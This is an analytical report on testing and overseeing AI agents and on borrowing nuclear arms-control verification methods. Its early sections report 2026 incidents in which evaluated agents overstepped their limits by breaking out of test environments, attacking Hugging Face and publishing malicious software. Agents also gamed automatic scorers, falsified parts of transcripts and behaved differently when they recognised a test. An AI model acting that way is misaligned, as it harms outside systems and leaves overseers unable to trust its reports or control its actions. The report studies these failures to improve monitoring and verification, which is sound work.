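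| How staff found out | An alert on 19 July, eight days after agents began to break into Hugging Face | A review that began on 23 July, for incidents dating back to April | An alert on 28 July, for behaviour that began on 25 July |

All three organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so containment depended on the test environment and on whoever was watching it.

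Faulty tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. At AISI, the instructions in a number of runs wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. That explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed.

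AISI's figures don't measure a general rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

Detection was only part of OpenAI's problem. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July. A lower threshold would not have helped on 27 June, because the alarm worked and people misjudged it. The 30-minute rule is meant for such cases.

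OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. A test with new kinds of misbehaviour would be better evidence.

The record of an agent's actions may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of them. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but either way a monitor needs at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic captured outside its environment.

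All three organisations have since changed their procedures:

- OpenAI now runs high-risk model code in stronger isolation, behind two separate layers of network controls, and bars high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which models have tools.
- Anthropic built its real-time classifier and asked outside testers to keep environments offline by default, check this before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable and state the limits as instructions. Its old prompt had told models that they had no internet access, which was false, when it could have told them not to use the internet.
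- AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation.

Tighter isolation makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker has internet access. AISI wants to keep tests as realistic as it can, and Anthropic allows exceptions to isolation if it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. The safety of these exceptions depends on how often the monitor misses such runs and how quickly it responds to the ones it catches.

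### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators test an agent to predict what it will do in use. The prediction fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Let *t* be the share of test runs in which it does so. Then

measured rate of harm = *t* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *t*) × (rate when it believes the situation is real)

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and does harm in 0.1 per cent of those, but does harm in 5 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real use. Evaluators would measure a harm rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent. After release, if the model treats everything as real, the rate would be 5 per cent, more than eight times as high. More test runs would not correct the error, and evaluators can't calculate the rate in real use from the measured rate without knowing what share of tests the model recognises. A model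 may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test runs. They also found that models broke rules less when they recognised a test, so this awareness may explain part of the improvement.

In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took the real internet for a test. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that publishing malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, and published the software. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four runs that its target was real but continued. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns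 that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

A model that suspects it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its honesty, or worse if it believes a cyberattack is only an exercise.

The incident reports don't give a rate for how often models recognise tests. AISI describes its evidence as mixed, and Anthropic was still investigating. Anthropic reruns a model with one detail of the environment changed. If the model stops attacking once it has clear evidence that a target is real, its earlier belief about the target probably affected its behaviour. Anthropic also examines the model's internal workings, which may reveal beliefs it doesn't write down.

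OpenAI found a related gap between test and use in preliminary experiments after the attack. Models' tendency to compromise systems during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when staff added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The experiments don't isolate the effect of models recognizing a test, because those instructions also tell a model how to behave. Still, a rate measured in a bare test environment may overstate the product's rate by a factor of a hundred, and a safe rate in the product may not hold for a customer who replaces the instructions.

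### After release

An agent's test results apply only to the version, tools, instructions and setting tested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators should reassess a system whenever its developer updates the model or substantially changes the software around it, and should not automatically apply a finding from one workplace to another. They work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from these reassessments, but the hundredfold difference in OpenAI's experiments supports their argument.

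For the grid agent, staff could rerun the same planted actions after every update and compare the miss and false alarm rates with the previous version's. They should also do this when the monitor changes, since a new classifier may miss actions the old one caught.

An agent's performance can worsen when conditions change even if the model stays the same, so retesting only after updates is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for repeated tests of military AI after purchase for this reason, and notes that there is no agreement on how often to run them. Lawmakers have chosen different intervals. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, while a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. A developer could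 release several models between audits, so a fixed schedule works best alongside retesting after each change.

Incident reports reveal failures that nobody planned for. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, for example, includes an agent that deleted shared code after misreading an instruction. Testbed staff can turn each entry into a new trial, but they need more detail than public records usually contain. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a short AI-generated summary of the breaches, which is enough to count an incident but not to reproduce it.

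METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and then whether particular training runs were the cause. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner.

Companies also have to compare records from the field with the test results. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a customer story, reports that the Claude Code monitor had blocked something in roughly 10 per cent of one team's sessions and presents this as evidence that the monitor works. But at the 0.4 per cent false alarm rate from Anthropic's tests, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^26). Most of the team's blocks could therefore be false alarms. Someone has to review a sample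 of the blocked actions to find out.

Missed harmful actions are even harder to count after release. In the earlier example, the monitor misses one harmful action for every two million actions, so reviewers who read 3,000 unflagged actions at random would almost certainly find none. They can plant harmless imitations of forbidden actions in the live system and count how many the monitor catches. They can also search old records again when they learn of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did. Reports from victims help, but Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in its case, and neither had noticed anything.

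### Privacy and cost

A complete record of an agent's work may contain passwords, customers' messages and trade secrets, so keeping one for monitoring may create a new target for theft. One way to limit this risk is to analyze the data where they are already stored. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it ran an openly available model on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company. Outside investigators can also work on the owner's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

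The electricity company could go further by having software scan everything, showing reviewers only the steps around an alarm, and deleting routine records after a fixed period. However, deleting records early can prevent the company from finding past breaches. Anthropic could find breaches from April only because it still had the transcripts in July.

Cost is the other common objection to monitoring, since a second model has to read each step the agent takes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the extra computing for each action is small, and the company no longer charges users on several plans for it. Human review is probably the larger expense. A company can therefore save a lot by paying for a classifier that raises fewer false alarms, as long as it measures how many harmful actions that classifier misses.

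## Whether these methods suit AI oversight

Much of the work on checking AI borrows from nuclear arms control: seals, random inspections, mock treaties and rehearsals in which colleagues play the other side. The case for borrowing rests on three premises:

- In both fields, engineers need to build tools before governments agree on a rule.
- In both, an inspector has to check a claim without learning the secrets around it.
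- In both, the inspected party may be a skilled opponent with a government's resources.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compares three families of nuclear agreements with a possible treaty on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. He concludes with "qualified optimism". He thinks the foreseeable problems would shrink to ones that arms control has already managed if engineers first developed private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and governments first set up an incomplete system that they could extend. Neither has happened yet. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, though he presents the views as his own.

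### Tools before the rule

Nuclear history supports starting early, but inspectors learned much of their work under weak agreements already in force. Baker found that each of the strongest verification systems had a weaker predecessor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first inspected only research reactors. During the 1960s it extended its inspections to all the nuclear sites that a state declared, and in the 1990s it extended them to undeclared sites in many states. Governments once considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty but now accept them. A testbed can prepare the instruments but can do only a little to get governments used to foreign inspectors.

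The IAEA's worst failure came from a badly chosen requirement. Its standard agreements for states without nuclear weapons concentrated on declared sites. Experts say this was because the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would report secret sites, that most states could not build a complete set of plants, and that nobody would accept wider access. Iraq then came close to building a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these inspections, so the inspections seem to have worked but covered too few buildings. If an AI testbed's scenarios include only declared clusters, the resulting requirements could have the same gap.

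The repair was also slow where the IAEA lacked authority. It could quickly start sampling dust and soil for traces of nuclear material because its existing agreements allowed this. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer states. A first AI agreement should therefore let inspectors adopt better tools without a new treaty.

The need for early work on AI verification depends on the agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common project. They thought states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited progress even after five years.

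### Checking a claim without exposing secrets

New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. The IAEA reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a leak of its confidential inspection data in almost three decades. So states have let inspectors work close to very sensitive objects, and the precautions seem to have worked.

Computers could improve on human inspectors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read every line of a checking program and confirm that it keeps only the agreed result. But he doubts that today's enclaves would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because companies designed them for commercial use.

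The soft cover worked because inspectors needed only to count the warheads, and the secret was in their design. In a data centre, the same measurement may contain both the evidence and the secret. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory that regularly submits brief, harmless-looking reports on its chip use. Together, the reports might reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

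Daley wants engineers to measure how much a verification system reveals when someone combines many reports with other sources, such as satellite images and job advertisements. A testbed would suit this well, because staff could give a red team six months of compliance reports and see what it works out about the laboratory. So the premise is sound, but AI engineers have to find their own equivalent of the soft cover, and for some claims there may not be one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the INF Treaty relied on physical measurements to tell missiles apart, and that no such measurement can confirm what a model will do.

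### Capable opponents

The strongest verification system in each of Baker's three families has had no known major failure, but each faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If inspectors detected three attempts out of three, their miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for clean test sessions. The worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests registered all six of North Korea's known explosions, which gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on its miss rate. North Korea also announced those tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect an explosion that a state tried to hide.

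Nobody can count the attempts that stayed secret. Baker suspects there were few, since a state that wants a weapon for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it. A company or government that trained a forbidden AI model might have much less reason to announce it.

Daley adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality. A government that believes a lead in AI would be permanent has more to gain from cheating and will probably spend more on it. The premise that both fields face capable opponents still holds, but nuclear methods may have faced an easier test than they would in AI.

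### Twenty-four nuclear inspection tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools that IAEA staff use to judge whether a state's nuclear programme is peaceful, and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The staff compare what the state reports, what inspectors measure and what other sources reveal, so a false statement has to fit all three. Krawec considers how hard each AI counterpart would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could be ready. She discusses three in detail:

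| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, papers, patents and shipping data on AI models and chips | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary extra reports | Companies publish details of computing use, misuse or red-team results | Medium | Companies have to agree |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | No body has the power to demand it |

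The hardware list would probably be the best evidence of the three. With two lists a year apart, an inspector could check whether the old stock, plus deliveries, minus removals, equals the new stock. Krawec rates the list low because of a lack of authority, and a data centre's staff could probably compile it without new technology. A government could rehearse the check in its own data centres, where it needs nobody else's consent.

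The ratings are one author's judgements, and she did not try any of the tools. They show that a nuclear method can suit AI technically but still be unusable until a law or treaty supports it.

### Differences between warheads and models

Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and even fewer places make them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that smuggled chips are harder to detect at a border because they emit no radiation. Enrichment plants scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. Data centres leave no such particles, although they draw a lot of power and give off heat.

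A model is even harder to track, because its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A state that dismantles a warhead under inspection has one fewer, but when a company deletes a model, an inspector can't be sure that no copy exists elsewhere. Other developers may also soon release a similar model. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

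Counting therefore suits chips much better than models, but a chip count is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. Daley notes that as developers learn to train models more efficiently, a training run within the legal limit may produce the abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Some models also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, which requires no new training run that inspectors could detect.

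States own warheads, whereas companies own most frontier models. Nuclear power stations are a closer comparison, since the IAEA inspects many that belong to private firms. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states eased this fear by accepting inspections at their own commercial plants. American and Chinese AI companies might need a similar assurance that their rivals face the same checks. Private ownership makes oversight easier in one respect, because a government can bind its own companies by law but not a rival state.

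Unlike a warhead, a model may also influence the result of its own test. Agents have falsified parts of their transcripts, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Arms control inspectors have long dealt with dishonest hosts, but never with an inspected object that can deceive them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, adds that deterrence works on opponents who weigh consequences and fear punishment, and an AI system outside human control may do neither. Cankaya's argument that a moderate chance of getting caught can deter a cheat therefore applies to a company but perhaps not to its model.

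Generous and colleagues also warn that developers train AI on published descriptions of how people detect its misbehaviour. They recommend studying dangerous AI in realistic conditions on a computer with no outside connections, which would be a kind of testbed.

### How fast each side changes

Even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. So engineers can spend years developing a warhead detector and still find much the same warheads in service when they finish.

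AI developers replace their best models much faster. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year after March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. An 18-month trial, such as the one Lucid plans, is about eleven times as long as that median stay.

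That comparison makes the change look somewhat larger than it is, because a new leader is often barely better than the old one. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3 and GPT-5.4 at 156.2, with margins of error of several points. The change in the top score over time is more informative. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A trial that began with the best model of August 2025 would still have been well out of date 13 months later.

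Defenders of long trials can reply that many of a testbed's products don't depend on which model is tested. The Nevada team had to synchronise its sensors' clocks, and engineers would have to do the same for a cluster's logs, whichever model it ran. A tamper-evident seal on a server cabinet works until someone replaces the cabinet. A standard format for signed evidence can last longer, and so can a red team's knowledge of how to forge a power reading or hide instructions in an email.

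The reply is convincing for these tools, but it doesn't save the following:

- a set of test questions that new models all answer correctly
- a pass mark based on last year's scores
- a classifier that engineers tuned to one model's misbehaviour
- a rule for recognising training from its power draw, if developers change how they train
- a limit on computing, if developers learn to do more with less

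Staff can keep the procedure for renewing these tools, but they have to budget for the renewal, which may be most of the work in model evaluation.

### Scale and undeclared computing

Lucid's trial would cover 16 chips, while a frontier cluster may have 100,000. Suppose each eight-chip server needs one monitoring device, and one installation in a thousand goes wrong. The trial's two servers would almost certainly have no faults, but the cluster's 12,500 would have about a dozen. Someone cheating could then tamper with another device and call it an installation fault.

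Random sampling is the strongest reply to concerns about scale, because a larger cluster doesn't need a larger sample. In 2023, Baker roughly estimated that inspections to count data-centre chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. That estimate needs updating, because Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though the number of chips grows more slowly because newer chips are more powerful. Sampling also doesn't make the devices easier to install. A trial on a few hundred servers would show whether installation faults stay rare.

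Neither sampling nor better installation can reveal a cluster that the owner never declared, and chips already go missing from official records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling. At an assumed $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $3 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres, which would prevent inspectors from concentrating on the largest sites.

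Nuclear inspectors also seldom found secret sites on their own. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Inspectors were still useful once they had a tip. Syria, for instance, told them that some material was for radiation shielding in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

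AMC Insights (2026) proposes a permanent network that would watch power grids, chip exports and cloud use for anomalies. A large enough anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, because governments have historically not demanded inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. Testbed staff could test the triggers by secretly setting up a small cluster and asking analysts to find it. Even a reliable trigger would not settle who acts on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this point about the IAEA, whose board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot ensure that anyone corrects it.

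### Access, staff and company influence

American developers can refuse to let the government test their models, so evaluators may never get the most worrying ones. States also accept nuclear inspections voluntarily, but they get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. A government could offer AI companies something comparable, such as the right to bid for public contracts. Krawec suggests that companies may also disclose more to avoid a stricter law, but this incentive lasts only while such a law seems likely. Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission, but only after the usual delay. These are good reasons to begin with voluntary access, but they don't help when a company has something serious to hide.

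Staff are also scarce. The roughly 50 people in IFP's estimate would have to serve as both builders and attackers, roles that trials should keep separate. Still, people learn this work by running trials, and nuclear laboratories already employ experts in seals, tampering and inspections. Those experts could help physically secure a cluster sooner than they could help evaluate a model. Some useful jobs also take little time. For example, IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining their database of public information.

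The companies under test supply the models, much of the expertise and perhaps the equipment, which could give them influence over the requirements. Baker describes a nuclear precedent in which large uranium and thorium producers opposed inspections of mining and ore processing, and the standard IAEA agreements left out mines and mills. But an AI testbed would have little to test without the companies, so a reasonable compromise is to let them provide equipment and explain their systems, but not choose the attacks or thresholds. Daley also proposes that testers disclose their funding, agree beforehand on which opponents to imitate, and let an independent team reproduce the results.

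### Whether trials postpone regulation

A company that dislikes a rule can always ask for more trials, and testers will usually find more failures. Daley describes this tactic in the debates on a nuclear test ban. A state can weaken the shock waves from an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how easily a state could do this depended on uncertain assumptions about rock, construction and secrecy. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

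Trials need not delay regulation, because governments can do both at the same time. They can already require companies to report incidents, keep records and protect whistleblowers, none of which depends on new tools. Baker's history suggests that modest early rules make stronger ones easier to adopt later. The charge of delay is fair when officials promise to act only once the tools are perfect, but they can instead set a date on which they will decide with whatever evidence they have.

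### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful sites, where they might also have spied. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

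Some invented figures show which part of this dispute a testbed could have helped with. Suppose 100 tremors a year are ambiguous and five of them are secret explosions. Inspectors choose three at random and always recognise an explosion when they visit the site. Their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98) ≈ 14 per cent

Now suppose better seismometers rule out 80 of the earthquakes, leaving 20 ambiguous tremors. The same method gives these chances:

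| Ambiguous tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

In this example, the better instruments help more than the four extra inspections. Testbed staff can produce such figures, which might have made the disagreement easier to resolve. But the figures can't show whether a 40 per cent chance of missing all five explosions is acceptable. That depends on the military value of the explosions, what would happen to a cheat who was caught, and how much spying the host would tolerate.

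A limit on AI training would raise the same issue. Baker and colleagues expect verifiers to reach conclusions such as a 90 per cent probability that a state is complying. Testbed staff could report how often they detect a hidden training run of a given size, how soon, and with how many false alarms. Governments would still have to decide which size matters and how many misses they can accept. Speed is especially important because detecting a forbidden run is too late once someone has copied the finished model.

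Daley also warns of a cycle in which a government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it demand more access. Published measurements of both detection and leakage could slow this cycle, but only if the two sides trust the people who made them, and that trust can be fragile. The exercise in which American and British staff played Tachonia and Avalonia showed how easily confidence in an inspection can break down, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

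### How well the methods fit

The ratings below show how well methods from nuclear arms control suit each kind of AI testbed. They don't measure how well today's AI tools work.

| Testbed | Fit | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Partial | Red teams, secret test material and repeated trials carry over. Physical measurement doesn't, and test questions soon become too easy. | Moderate: CAISI and UK AISI already run such tests, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed how they can fail. |
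| Cluster verification | Good for declared clusters, poor for undeclared ones | Inspectors can count and seal chips, compare records and check samples. Hidden clusters leave fewer traces than enrichment plants. | Thin: Baker's comparison supports the fit, but Lucid seems to have published no results and nobody has tested a complete system on a frontier cluster. |
| Agent monitoring | Weak for inspection tools, good for build-and-test cycles | Protected records and planted violations carry over. An agent may recognise a test or falsify evidence, which a warhead can't do. | Moderate: the 2026 containment failures show the problem clearly, but published miss rates for one monitor range from 17 to 81 per cent. |
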